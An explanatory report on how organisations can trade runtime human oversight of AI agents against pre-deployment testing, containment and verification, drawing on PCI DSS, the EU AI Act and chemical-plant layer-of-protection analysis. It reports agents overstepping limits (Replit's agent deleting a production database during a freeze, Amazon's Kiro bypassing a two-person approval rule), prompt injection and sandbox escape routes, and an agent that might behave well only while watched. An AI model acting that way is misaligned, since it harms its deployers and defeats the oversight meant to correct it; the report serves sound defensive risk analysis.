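# Trading human oversight against pre-deployment assurance for AI agents

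## Oversight, assurance and the risk that remains

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions through tools, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or moving money. An organisation can reduce the risk from an agent in two broad ways. Runtime oversight means that people or automated monitors check the agent's actions while it is in use and can stop or reverse them. Pre-deployment assurance is the evidence and safeguards that the organisation puts in place beforehand by testing the agent, attacking it, limiting what it can reach and proving properties of the software around it. Both reduce harm and cost money, so a practical question is how much less of one an organisation can do, without adding to the risk, if it does more of the other. Answering this requires a common measure, and the simplest is the expected number of damaging failures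 after every safeguard has acted.

### Why the risk depends on actions taken during use

An AI agent has often acted before anyone checks its work, so its mistakes can't simply be ignored like a chatbot's bad answer. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a founder's production database during a freeze on changes, and the founder found out afterwards. That same year, Amazon's agent Kiro was assigned to fix a bug while running with the high-level permissions of one of the company's engineers. It bypassed a rule that two people must approve any change to live systems, and knocked out a cloud service in mainland China for about thirteen hours. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) recounts both cases and analyses 695 documented incidents. It concludes that what a person can see, stop and undo depends on how much the agent does between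 points of human involvement. The deployer sets that amount, so the same model on the same task can fail differently in two organisations.

A failure rate therefore describes a whole system rather than the model alone. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, divide this system into the model, the harness (the software that supplies tools, memory and permissions), the environment, and the person or institution that delegates the task. Changing the harness changes the system's behaviour, even if the model stays the same.

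Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that an organisation cannot rely on testing everything in advance. Developers build agents to work out their own steps in situations nobody specified, so no one can list all the possible sequences of actions. Testing multi-step behaviour also costs much more than testing single answers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors, adds that an agent which keeps information across sessions may stop behaving as it did when its deployer approved it.

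### Forms of runtime oversight

Under approval of each action, the agent pauses until a person says yes or no. Under live monitoring, the agent proceeds while a person watches and can step in. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, show that the two differ in kind rather than degree, because approval requires a human contribution before anything can proceed, while a monitored process runs by itself unless someone intervenes. The difference matters most when the person is away, since an agent that needs approval stops and a monitored one continues.

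Approving every action takes a lot of human time. At one minute per action, an agent that takes 10,000 actions a month would need about 167 hours of review, roughly one full-time job. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. If she reviews each one carefully, she is doing the work herself again. What a reviewer can catch also depends on what they are shown. Zhu and Cai point out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong argument in one low-level command, while a person who sees every command may miss the important one among hundreds.

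Sampled review afterwards takes less work because someone reads only a portion of the logs each day or week. It corrects the agent's future behaviour, but the reviewed action stands unless the organisation can reverse it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) places such work in a "systemic" layer of oversight, where a designer watches for drift over many tasks and eventually retrains the system. For irreversible actions, such as payments or emails to outsiders, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) judges retrospective review insufficient by itself where the irreversibility would leave an unacceptable risk. The organisation can avoid this problem by holding back a batch of actions until someone has reviewed it, though this delays the actions.

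Automated monitors are programs, often AI models, that check actions as the agent proposes them. Many real arrangements combine them with human approval. The AI company Anthropic does this in its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic says that fixed rules first allow actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, and a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) judges most of the rest. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the system falls back to human approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

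### Forms of pre-deployment assurance

Testing means running the agent on tasks that resemble its future work and counting its failures. Because some failures appear only over many steps, agents need to be tested in whole environments with working tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes Anthropic's tool Petri, in which one AI agent builds and runs such environments while language models score the transcripts and pass the most worrying ones to people. Testing lowers the failure rate only if developers fix the problems it finds or the organisation decides not to deploy the agent.

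In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people or programs try to make the agent fail. They look for what an opponent could make it do, whereas ordinary tests estimate how often it goes wrong on its own. A common attack is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read.

Containment is the use of technical limits on what an agent can reach or change. It includes restricted permissions and sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running the agent's commands. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why a sandbox must restrict both files and network connections. A hijacked agent with unrestricted network access could send secret keys to an outsider, and one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and gain network access that way.

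Containment has features of both assurance and oversight, because engineers build it before deployment but it takes effect during use, when it blocks something the agent attempts. Anthropic presents its sandbox as a set of boundaries, defined in advance, that replace a permission prompt for each command. Some writers would call this oversight. Baum and Laux use the term "anticipatory" oversight for limits that people set beforehand and revise with experience, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) includes setting boundaries before the agent starts in the oversight work of software developers. The choice of label doesn't affect the calculation as long as each limit is counted only once. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) gives a sensible rule for the order of work, in which permissions and separated environments are the first line of defence and supervision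 handles the decisions they leave open.

Formal verification is mathematical proof that software has a stated property. Nobody can yet prove that a large language model will behave well in general, but engineers can prove things about the program that surrounds it. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) describes a program called a governor, which keeps a count that never decreases and halts the agent once the count reaches a budget. Only a fixed number of further actions can complete between checks, so the agent can exceed the budget by at most a known amount, which more frequent checks reduce. The proof does not rely on probability or the model's outputs. It establishes a limit on how much the agent can do, but not whether any particular action is wise.

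### The residual-risk equation

These safeguards act one after another on a stream of proposed actions, and a simple product describes what gets through:

R = N × p × m × k

N is the number of consequential actions the agent proposes in a period. The failure rate p is the probability that a proposed action is harmful. The miss rate m is the share of harmful actions that oversight fails to stop. The uncontained share k is the share of missed actions whose damage the technical limits do not prevent. The residual risk R is then the expected number of damaging failures in the period.

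An operations agent that looks after a company's servers might propose 10,000 consequential actions a month, such as restarting services, changing settings, granting access and deleting old data. If p is 0.2%, m is 0.5 and k is 0.2, then on average 20 of those actions are harmful. Oversight stops 10 of them, containment makes 8 of the other 10 harmless, and 2 do damage. If the damaging actions occur independently, about one month in seven will have none and about one in twenty will have five or more.

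Quite different arrangements lead to the same figure.

| Arrangement | p | m | k | R per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Failure rate halved, no review | 0.1% | 1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Containment twice as tight, no review | 0.2% | 1 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Failure rate doubled, closer review | 0.4% | 0.25 | 0.2 | 2 |

The second row shows that if the company can halve p, it can stop all review, which raises m to 1, without changing the expected damage.

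Srivastava and Sah (2026) derive a similar equation in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*. Their expected loss per decision is the probability of failure, times the probability that a failure causes harm at a given level of automation, times the average severity of the harm. The middle term corresponds to m and k together. In their worked example, a lender's system handles 1,000 loan applications a month and fails on 3% of them. With almost no human involvement, 85% of the failures cause harm, resulting in 25.5 incidents a month. Human review reduces the share to 15%, or 4.5 incidents a month. These figures are invented for illustration, as are those for the operations agent.

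### The exchange rate

The exchange rate between two safeguards is how much one can weaken when the other is strengthened by a given amount, without changing the residual risk. With N and k fixed, R stays constant exactly when p × m does. The rate is therefore one for one in proportional terms, so a tenfold cut in p offsets a tenfold rise in m.

In percentage points, how much m can rise for a given cut in p depends on the starting value of p. For the operations agent, p × m must stay at 0.001. Cutting p from 0.20% to 0.19% lets m rise by 2.6 percentage points, while cutting it from 0.11% to 0.10% lets m rise by 9. Anyone who quotes a rate in percentage points therefore has to give the value of p at which it applies.

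The rise in m is also limited, because m cannot exceed 1. It can rise tenfold only if oversight starts out missing a tenth of harmful actions or fewer. Oversight that misses half of them halves the damage, so halving p would fully make up for removing it. Weaker oversight can be replaced with a smaller cut in p, and weak oversight may be common. In one Anthropic experiment, human reviewers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and an automated monitor caught 89%. At those rates, a 14% cut in p would make up for losing the reviewers, but it would take a ninefold cut to make up for losing the monitor.

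Calculating risk as a product of factors can make a comparison look more informative than it is. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes after new software reactivated dormant code. Srivastava and Sah set the probability of failure at 0.98, the probability that a failure causes harm at 0.9 and the maximum exposure at $500 million, then compare two remedies. Better testing lowers the probability of failure to 0.1 and the expected loss to $45 million. Closer oversight lowers the probability that a failure causes harm to 0.15 and the expected loss to about $74 million. Testing comes out ahead only because they assumed it would cut its factor nearly tenfold, while oversight would cut its factor sixfold. The 0.98 is also doubtful, because they obtained it by treating one actual loss as an average.

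### What it costs to move each term

The exchange rate between oversight and pre-deployment assurance depends on how the safeguards act on the agent's stream of actions, regardless of their price. An organisation pays for testing once per version of the agent and for oversight once per action.

Suppose reviewing an action costs $1 and a $30,000 programme of testing and repair would halve p. The company in the example could then stop reviewing actions, save $10,000 a month and recover the cost of the programme in three months. If the supplier replaced the model every month and the programme had to start again each time, the company would lose money. At 100,000 actions a month, it would recover the cost of one programme in nine days. Volume affects how quickly the programme pays for itself, but not how far p must fall to make up for the loss of review.

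Assurance and oversight can both be made to take fewer resources. Logs from the old version can sometimes replace part of the new testing. In an experiment in *agent-risk* (2026), existing logs alone weren't enough to settle either of two decisions about changing a deployed agent, but rerunning only what the logs left unresolved settled both, with half the agent calls of a live test. Automated monitors greatly reduce the resources oversight takes per action. Anthropic says its classifier adds a small number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) to each tool call.

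Srivastava and Sah prove that a budget should be divided so that the last dollar spent on preventing failures reduces the expected loss by as much as the last dollar spent on stopping failures from causing harm. When the expected loss is a product of terms, this means the last dollar spent on each should cut its term by the same percentage. They then infer that highly automated systems should shift spending towards oversight. The product alone does not support this, because a high chance of harm per failure also makes each prevented failure worth more. The inference needs the further premise that the first steps of oversight are cheap where there has been little of it. That is often plausible, but an organisation would have to check it against its own costs.

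### What the equation assumes

An organisation can apply the one-for-one rate only if it knows the terms. Damage reports cover only the harm that oversight failed to stop, so estimating p also requires a record of the harmful actions that oversight blocked, which many organisations do not keep. Tests can also fail to separate the terms. Anthropic reports that none of 720 attempts succeeded when the testing firm Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against three Anthropic models. The automated monitor was switched on throughout, so the result reflects p and m together, not p alone.

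Trading one safeguard against another also requires that they fail independently. Even if they don't, multiplying the terms is valid as long as the organisation measures m on harmful actions and k on the harmful actions that oversight missed. But for trading, a change in one term must also leave the others unchanged, which isn't the case when one weakness defeats several safeguards. Workload can also make the terms depend on each other. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models reviewers who become less reliable after a certain number of reviews, so m rises with N.

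Next, p must be the same in testing and in use. A new tool, a new kind of request or an accumulating memory can change it. It can also change from one action to the next. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* proposes, as a hypothesis to be tested, that an error contaminates the information the agent uses afterwards, so that one incident raises the chance of another. If this is right, failures come in clusters, and a month without incidents is weaker evidence of a low p than it seems.

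Finally, R counts all failures equally. Anthropic grades harm from 0, for a reversible slip such as overwriting a scratch file, through 7, for deleting rows from a production database, to 10, for leaking a company's entire source code. Turan assigns a penalty of 50 for letting through an action that a guard should have blocked, 5 for one that needed approval and 1 for a false alarm, which R omits. Multiplying R by a severity score helps to rank designs, though *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026), which builds such a score for agents, warns against reading the result as an absolute loss. A company can also compute R separately for each band of severity, with its own p, m and k. The operations agent's two failures a month might be two restarted services or two lost databases, and a sandbox that prevents most of the restarts may do nothing to prevent the database losses.

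## Deciding whether one safeguard may replace another

Even when two arrangements have the same residual risk on paper, an organisation needs rules about who may swap one for the other and on what conditions. Payment card security has had such rules since at least 2012. They cover compensating controls, which are safeguards a company uses instead when it cannot meet a requirement as written.

### Compensating controls in payment security

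Companies that handle card payments must follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024), which covers areas such as encryption, passwords and network monitoring. A company can consider a substitute safeguard, called a compensating control, only if a legitimate and documented technical or business constraint prevents it from meeting a requirement as stated. Lauren Holloway, the council's director of data security standards, said in an interview published by the council that the constraint is often an old system that nobody can update.

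A real constraint is necessary but not enough to justify a substitute. The substitute must also meet the intent and rigour of the original requirement and provide a similar level of defence. It must go "above and beyond" the standard's other requirements, address the added risk of not following the original, and keep working in the future.

The standard illustrates "above and beyond" with a company that doesn't encrypt the passwords its administrators send over the network. PCI DSS doesn't accept complex passwords and intruder lockouts as a substitute, because neither stops someone from reading a password in transit and the standard already requires both.

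A better case is a company using software with a known flaw that the supplier has not yet fixed. The company could separate the affected part of its network, let only the necessary devices connect to it, and monitor all traffic to the weak point. These measures all act on the route an attacker would use. A company can also count a measure that PCI DSS requires elsewhere, if it isn't already required for the item under review.

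The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes security controls for American federal agencies, has a shorter test. Its glossary defines *compensating controls* as controls used in place of the baseline ones that provide "equivalent or comparable protection". The definition does not require a company to face a constraint or exceed its existing duties, so a company that merely preferred a different control could satisfy it. PCI DSS does not allow a compensating control on the basis of preference alone.

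### The worksheet and the assessor

For each requirement it wants to meet this way, the company fills in a worksheet. The company records the constraint, describes the substitute, states the objective of the original control and the objective the substitute meets, and identifies any added risk. It then explains how it tested and will maintain the substitute.

An assessor decides whether the substitute is good enough and must thoroughly re-evaluate it at every annual assessment. The PCI Security Standards Council (2012) explained that it does not approve substitutes itself because it isn't on site and so cannot review a company's whole security environment. The same substitute may therefore pass at one company and fail at another. Under guidance the council released in June 2026, an assessor who helped design or implement a control cannot assess it.

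*All About INFI*, by O'Connor and Bloomfield of the council's staff, illustrates the judgement with a made-up rule that employees must cycle to work five days a week to limit air pollution. A company that provides a shuttle bus in bad weather has a valid compensating control, because nobody chose the weather and a shared bus still limits pollution. An employee who rides a quad bike instead has broken the rule, because no constraint made it necessary and it works against the rule's purpose.

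### The customized approach

PCI DSS has a separate route, the customized approach, for a company that could meet a requirement as written but chooses not to. Most requirements state an objective, and the company may design its own control to achieve it. The company doesn't have to show that a constraint prevents it from meeting the requirement, but it must provide more evidence. It must analyse the risk, test the control, keep monitoring it and give the results to the assessor, who then devises and runs further tests.

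The council's 2026 guidance reserves this route for organisations with strong risk management and the staff to maintain their own controls. Companies that assess themselves by questionnaire cannot use it, and some requirements are not eligible for it. A company also can't make up for a weak customized control by adding a compensating control.

For AI agents, the customized approach is often the closer model. An organisation that wants to test more and supervise less, or the reverse, is usually making a choice about cost and speed, so it should expect to provide the more extensive evidence that this approach requires.

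### An agent with unfinished tests

The PCI DSS criteria are easy to apply to a proposal to replace an agent's tests with human approval, though the standard has no rule about this specific case. Suppose the company with the operations agent has an internal rule that an agent must pass 200 test scenarios, including some prompt-injection attacks, before it is used on live servers. By the launch date, the team has run 80. The agent's owner proposes to launch anyway and have an engineer approve every action.

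The proposal probably fails the entry condition. O'Connor and Bloomfield state that business convenience to please customers is not a constraint and that poor planning is not a valid reason for a compensating control. A launch date the company set for itself, or a test programme that started late, is one or the other. The owner would have a better case if the missing scenarios involved an old billing system that has no test copy.

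Meeting the intent of the rule is also harder than it looks. The company tests the agent to find and fix its failures. An engineer who rejects a harmful action prevents the damage from that action, but the fault remains unless someone records the rejection and passes it to the developers. The owner's offer would have to include this recording and reporting.

Whether approval gives a similar level of defence depends on how much it catches. Human reviewers in the Anthropic experiment caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. Approval that caught this share would make up for a failure rate only about 16% higher than the tested agent's. Nobody knows how much higher the half-tested agent's rate is, because the team skipped the tests that would have shown it. Like the sound measure in the password problem, approval may also act on the wrong part of the attack and miss the particular failures that the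 tests were meant to find. A hidden instruction in a document could lead the agent to request access for an attacker's account, and an engineer who sees only the request may notice nothing odd.

Proposed trades will probably fail most often because the company already owed the human review it is offering. If its rules already require approval before any agent deletes data or grants access, offering that approval adds nothing. In payments, the PCI Security Standards Council has published principles for AI systems, in which it expects a responsible human to oversee the whole process of creating and deploying software, with validation before and throughout deployment. These principles are guidance, but a company that follows them already has to do both, so it has nothing to trade. However, they let human authorisation range from blanket approval to approval of each change, depending on a risk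 analysis. An owner whose analysis called for only blanket approval could fairly claim credit for requiring stricter approval.

Skipping the tests can also make the approval worse. Reviewers learn from test results which mistakes this agent tends to make, and without those results the engineer doesn't know what to look for. Approving every action is roughly a full-time job, so the engineer may start to rush. The failure rate and the miss rate may then both be higher than the owner assumed.

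Finally, a compensating control covers only the period after it starts. If the agent has already run for three months without the tests, requiring human approval from today leaves those months uncovered.

A stronger proposal would rely more on containment. For the billing system that has no test copy, the worksheet might look like this.

| Worksheet field | Entry that an assessor could accept |
|---|---|
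| Constraint | No test copy of the billing system exists, and the supplier cannot deliver one before March |
| Compensating controls | The agent can read billing settings but has no permission to change them; an engineer makes each change by hand |
| Objective | Original: find and fix harmful behaviour before it affects billing. Substitute: no action by the agent takes effect in billing |
| Identified risk | The engineer may carry out a harmful suggestion without noticing |
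| Validation | Staff instructed the agent to change billing settings in many ways, and the permissions blocked every attempt |
| Maintenance | The team repeats the check after each software update, and the exception ends on 31 March |

This arrangement makes the agent less useful, and the company uses engineers' time to make up for the missing tests. But the assessor can directly check the main claim, that the agent cannot change billing settings.

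### Where the law requires both safeguards

Where the law requires both testing and human oversight, neither can replace the other. The European Union's AI Act requires both for high-risk systems, which include many used in education and employment. This category would usually include an agent that screens job applicants but not one that restarts a retailer's servers.

*Article 9*, as given on the European Commission's page, requires the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed, to set metrics and probabilistic thresholds in advance and test the system against them before it goes on the market. The provider must first reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then use control measures, where appropriate, for risks that it cannot eliminate. This order differs from the residual-risk equation, in which halving the failure rate and halving the miss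 rate count as equally good. Under Article 9, a provider may not leave in a fault that it could feasibly design out just because a reviewer would probably catch it.

Article 9 also requires the remaining risk to be acceptable both for each hazard and overall. A very low risk from one hazard therefore cannot offset an unacceptable risk from another.

The Act requires human oversight in addition to this. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to monitor a high-risk system in use, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Their oversight should deal in particular with risks that remain despite the Act's other requirements, which presupposes that the provider has met those requirements. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on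 it, however well the system does in tests. There are exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

The Act leaves room for trading above these minimums. Article 14 requires oversight to be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context, and Article 9 refers to an "appropriate balance" in how providers implement the requirements. On a natural reading, good test results could justify replacing approval of each action with live monitoring, but not removing people's ability to intervene. The Act doesn't specify how good the results must be to justify a given reduction in oversight.

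According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*, providers must also keep collecting and analysing data on a system's performance after sale, throughout its lifetime, to check whether it still complies. This duty differs from human oversight under Article 14 because the provider studies how the system performs across its customers, while the deployer's staff supervise the system they use.

The duties in Articles 9 and 14 do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect a week earlier and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as toys. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason for the delay was to make sure companies had the necessary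 standards and guidelines first.

The amendment does not postpone the chapter containing Article 72, and ComplexDiscovery (2026) confirms that the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 did not change. But the amendment does postpone the provisions that define which systems are high-risk, so Article 72's monitoring duty probably has little practical effect before December 2027. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template for monitoring plans.

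Many existing systems may remain exempt for longer, because the Act covers a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only once its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

The amendment also lets the Commission limit certain AI Act requirements, including those on testing and oversight, where EU product legislation already protects people at least as well and the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission must specify the systems and conditions by 2 August 2027. This test resembles NIST's equivalence test, except that a regulator applies it once to a whole class of systems and companies cannot exempt themselves.

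### Relaxing approval for a reliable agent

In the companion report on agents included in the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that approval requirements can be relaxed over time if an agent demonstrates reliability, so that its autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". They want developers to use performance data to decide when to relax the requirements, and deployers to match the form of oversight to the risk, reversibility and complexity of each action.

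They argue, in part, that having people approve every action stops working because people who see many prompts begin to accept them without looking. They cite Anthropic's finding that experienced users more often approve actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. These users still supervise the agent by stepping in when something looks wrong.

Bengio and colleagues want evidence first and less approval afterwards, the reverse of the operations agent's owner's proposal to offer approval in place of evidence. Their trade doesn't require a constraint, so its nearest equivalent in PCI DSS is again the customized approach. The principle sets no figure for how reliable an agent must be, so each organisation has to set its own schedule for relaxing review. Elsewhere in the same report, Bengio and colleagues recommend that outside evaluators verify whether an agent meets the criteria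 for deployment, and that the organisation keep reassessing it in use. They also describe an Amazon Web Services scheme in which agents start under mandatory human oversight and automatically lose autonomy when the system detects a security event.

Bengio and colleagues limit their advice to agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning. It does not cover an agent that works as built but pursues the wrong goals. A good record is weaker evidence for such an agent, because the agent might behave well only while people are checking.

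The Singapore principle and the AI Act seem partly compatible for high-risk systems in Europe. A deployer could monitor a system's actions instead of approving each one, as long as its staff could still understand, override and stop the system.

### Arguments for and against case-by-case substitution

The main argument for allowing substitutions is flexibility. Holloway describes it as a primary goal of the current version of PCI DSS, because organisations use different methods to reach the same security objective. Fixed rules also become outdated. Under a rule that a person must approve every dangerous command, the human reviewers in the Anthropic experiment would have met the requirement and the automated monitor would not, even though the monitor caught far more. A formal exception process lets a company adopt the better safeguard and leaves a record of why. Without one, a team under pressure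 may skip the requirement and not report it.

The first objection to letting a company replace one safeguard with another is that the company makes its own case. It describes its own constraint, chooses the objective its substitute must meet, reports its own tests and usually hires the assessor. Independence rules stop assessors from judging their own designs, but they don't remove the company's interest in a favourable answer. Human approval is an especially tempting substitute because it is easy to promise and few people ask how well it works. One speaker in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people see it as a "panacea". Even the AI Act may rely on it too heavily. The Act requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. But *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis,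 finds that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of that bias.

Exceptions can also become permanent. PCI DSS still lets shops protect the connections of existing payment terminals with SSL and early TLS, encryption protocols with known weaknesses, if they can show that the terminals are not open to any known attack. The council calls SSL outdated and strongly recommends replacing it as soon as possible. It bars the old protocols from new terminals and makes service providers write a migration plan, but the 2024 standard sets no final date. Likewise, an assessor must review ordinary compensating controls every year but may renew them without limit. The FBI's security policy for criminal justice data, as quoted in The Art of Service's *Compensating Control*, permits compensating controls for logging in from certain phones and tablets only as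 "temporary measures".

An expiry date deals with much of this problem. For an agent, the exception should also lapse whenever the supplier changes the model, because the evidence for it was about the old model. Neither measure helps when exceptions accumulate. If five teams each launch an agent with unfinished tests and name the same two engineers as reviewers, each worksheet could look sound on its own. An assessor who read them one at a time might pass all five, even though the two engineers would have about five full-time jobs' worth of review between them.

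## Expressing both safeguards in the same unit

To judge whether one safeguard can replace another, an assessor needs to know how much risk each removes. Chemical engineers have long faced this problem, because a control system, an alarm, an operator and a relief valve may all guard against the same explosion. They rate each by the same measure, the probability that it fails when it is needed.

### Layers of protection analysis

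Layers of protection analysis (LOPA) estimates how often a single cause will lead to a single consequence. Several chemical companies developed versions of the method in the 1990s, and the first textbook appeared in 2001. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, think engineers have probably carried out several million of these analyses. They expect the method to be right only to the nearest factor of ten.

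The analyst starts with the initiating frequency, the number of times a year the cause occurs. The analyst then lists the independent protection layers, each able to stop the accident without help from the others. Each layer has a probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it does not work when the cause occurs. Multiplying the initiating frequency by all the PFDs gives the expected number of accidents a year. The analyst compares this with a tolerable frequency, which the company sets according to how bad the accident would be. If the expected number is too high, dividing the tolerable frequency by it gives the PFD that one more layer would need.

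This restates the residual-risk equation. The initiating frequency is N × p over a year, and the miss rate m and the uncontained share k are both PFDs.

LOPA is stricter about what may enter the product. *The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method* (Frederickson, 2002) reproduces a draft annex to IEC 61511, the international standard for protective systems in process plants. The annex requires a layer to cut the risk at least tenfold, target the specific hazard, work independently of the other layers, be dependable and be open to regular testing. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (Process Safety Leadership Group, 2009), British guidance written after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, adds that a layer must be complete, meaning that it must detect the danger, determine what to do and do it in time. An alarm alone is therefore not a layer, because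 someone still has to close a valve.

Neither of the operations agent's safeguards would qualify, because both fall well short of a tenfold cut. The agent's oversight misses half of harmful actions, and its containment fails on a fifth of the rest.

### A chemical-plant example

The draft annex works through the example of a polymer reactor. High pressure could burst a plastic column attached to the reactor and release flammable vapour. One possible cause is a loss of cooling water, which has happened once in 15 years, and which the team cautiously rounds to once in 10. The other is a failure of the control loop that regulates the steam heating the reactor.

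| | Cooling water lost | Steam control fails |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating frequency (per year) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Control of ignition sources | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Control loop shuts off steam | 0.1 | no credit |
| Alarm, and operator shuts off steam | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Restricted access to the area | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Relief valve | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Accidents per year | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |

The second column gives no credit for the control loop because that scenario begins with the loop's failure. The first result already meets the company's criterion, but the team adds an automatic steam shutdown with a PFD of 0.01 because it costs little. The shutdown divides both results by 100, bringing the combined rate from the two causes to 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ accidents a year.

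The alarm entry in the second column looks wrong, because that alarm sounds when cooling water runs low, and the water keeps flowing when only the steam control fails. The reactor also has a pressure alarm, but the new shutdown appears to use the same pressure sensor, so the team could not count both the pressure alarm and the shutdown. Without the alarm, the second cause is ten times as likely to end in an accident, and the total is about nine times the annex's figure.

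Such mistakes are common. After the Buncefield explosion, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) reviewed early LOPA studies of fuel tanks and found optimistic figures for human error, operators counted twice and no allowance for shared causes of failure. Bridges and colleagues complain that analysts copy PFDs from published lists without checking that their own equipment achieves them.

They also find that analysts define a layer too narrowly. In studies by several companies, relief valves had a PFD between 0.001 and 0.02. But the probability that someone had left a nearby valve closed, cutting the relief valve off from the vessel, was between 0.01 and 0.04, so the relief valve was often the more reliable part of its layer. Similarly, the PFD of an agent's sandbox should include the chance that someone has left an administrator's password where the agent can use it.

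### The same steps for the operations agent

The operations agent proposes about 20 harmful actions a month, or 240 a year. Their consequences differ, so LOPA would require a separate analysis of each type. Suppose one of the 240 each year is an attempt to delete the live customer database, and the company would tolerate losing it once in 1,000 years. The company then needs to cut the risk by a factor of 1,000.

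The company could use three layers. An automated monitor blocks most such attempts, an engineer must approve every deletion, and the storage system keeps deleted data for 30 days where the agent cannot reach it. If each layer has a PFD of 0.1, the expected frequency is 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 a year, which just meets the target.

Testing is not on the list because a layer has to act when something goes wrong, and testing is over by then. Teaching slides from Purdue University exclude training and preventive maintenance for the same reason. Testing and repair instead reduce risk by lowering the initiating frequency. If they cut the attempts from one a year to one in ten years, the company could drop any one of the three layers and still meet its target for this accident. Both safeguards can therefore be measured in factors of ten, and a tenfold improvement in the agent reduces risk as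 much as one good layer.

The engineer may not be a good layer. Reviewers in the Anthropic experiment missed 86.4% of dangerous commands. If the engineer missed that share instead of 10%, the company would expect to lose the database about once in 116 years. The monitor in that experiment missed 11%, close to the 10% required of one layer.

The company must also add up the frequencies of the different causes, as the reactor team did. The agent might mistake the live database for a test copy, or it might obey an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a support ticket. A layer that works against one cause may fail against the other. The reactor team could draw on 15 years of operating records, while a new version of an agent has none.

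### Safety integrity levels

When a plant needs an automatic protective system to close the remaining gap, engineers state the system's required strength as a safety integrity level (SIL). IEC 61508, the general standard for such systems, defines four levels.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
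| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The probabilities apply to a system that has to act no more than once a year. For one that acts more often, the standard uses the hourly rates in the last column. An agent monitor that faces 240 harmful actions a year and misses a tenth of them lets through 24, or about 0.003 an hour, which is roughly 270 times the upper limit for SIL 1. A miss rate that would be respectable for a rarely used shutdown system is poor for a safeguard that has to act nearly every day.

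To claim a level, the developers must meet the numerical target and also satisfy requirements on how they design, manage and verify the system, because a calculation based on parts wearing out does not account for design mistakes.

### How much credit a human response can earn

Process-safety guidance allows little credit for human response. According to HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, an ordinary alarm and the operator who answers it can reduce risk by a factor of up to 10. A plant that wants to claim more must meet the full standard for safety-instrumented systems. The guidance on fuel storage then requires a specialist assessment of the human part, and it rules out safety integrity level (SIL) 2 or higher for any function that includes an operator's response. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond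 administrative controls)*, limit the credit for human response in layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1.

Bridges and colleagues set conditions even for using 0.1. They normally want the operator to have more than 5 minutes to respond from a control room, or more than 10 if the work is out in the plant. If experts judge that the operator has less than 15 minutes to notice the problem, diagnose it and act, the team must justify the 0.1 by calculation or site data. The same applies if there are no explicit instructions, if several people must act together, or if nothing shows the operator whether the action worked. A response that requires diagnosing a novel fault gets no credit.

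Good results in drills do not raise the ceiling. Three companies ran 98 drills on 12 alarm responses, and the operators performed every one correctly and in time, yet each response still counts as 0.1. The drills also did not test whether the operator would notice the alarm, because the tester handed the operator a card describing it.

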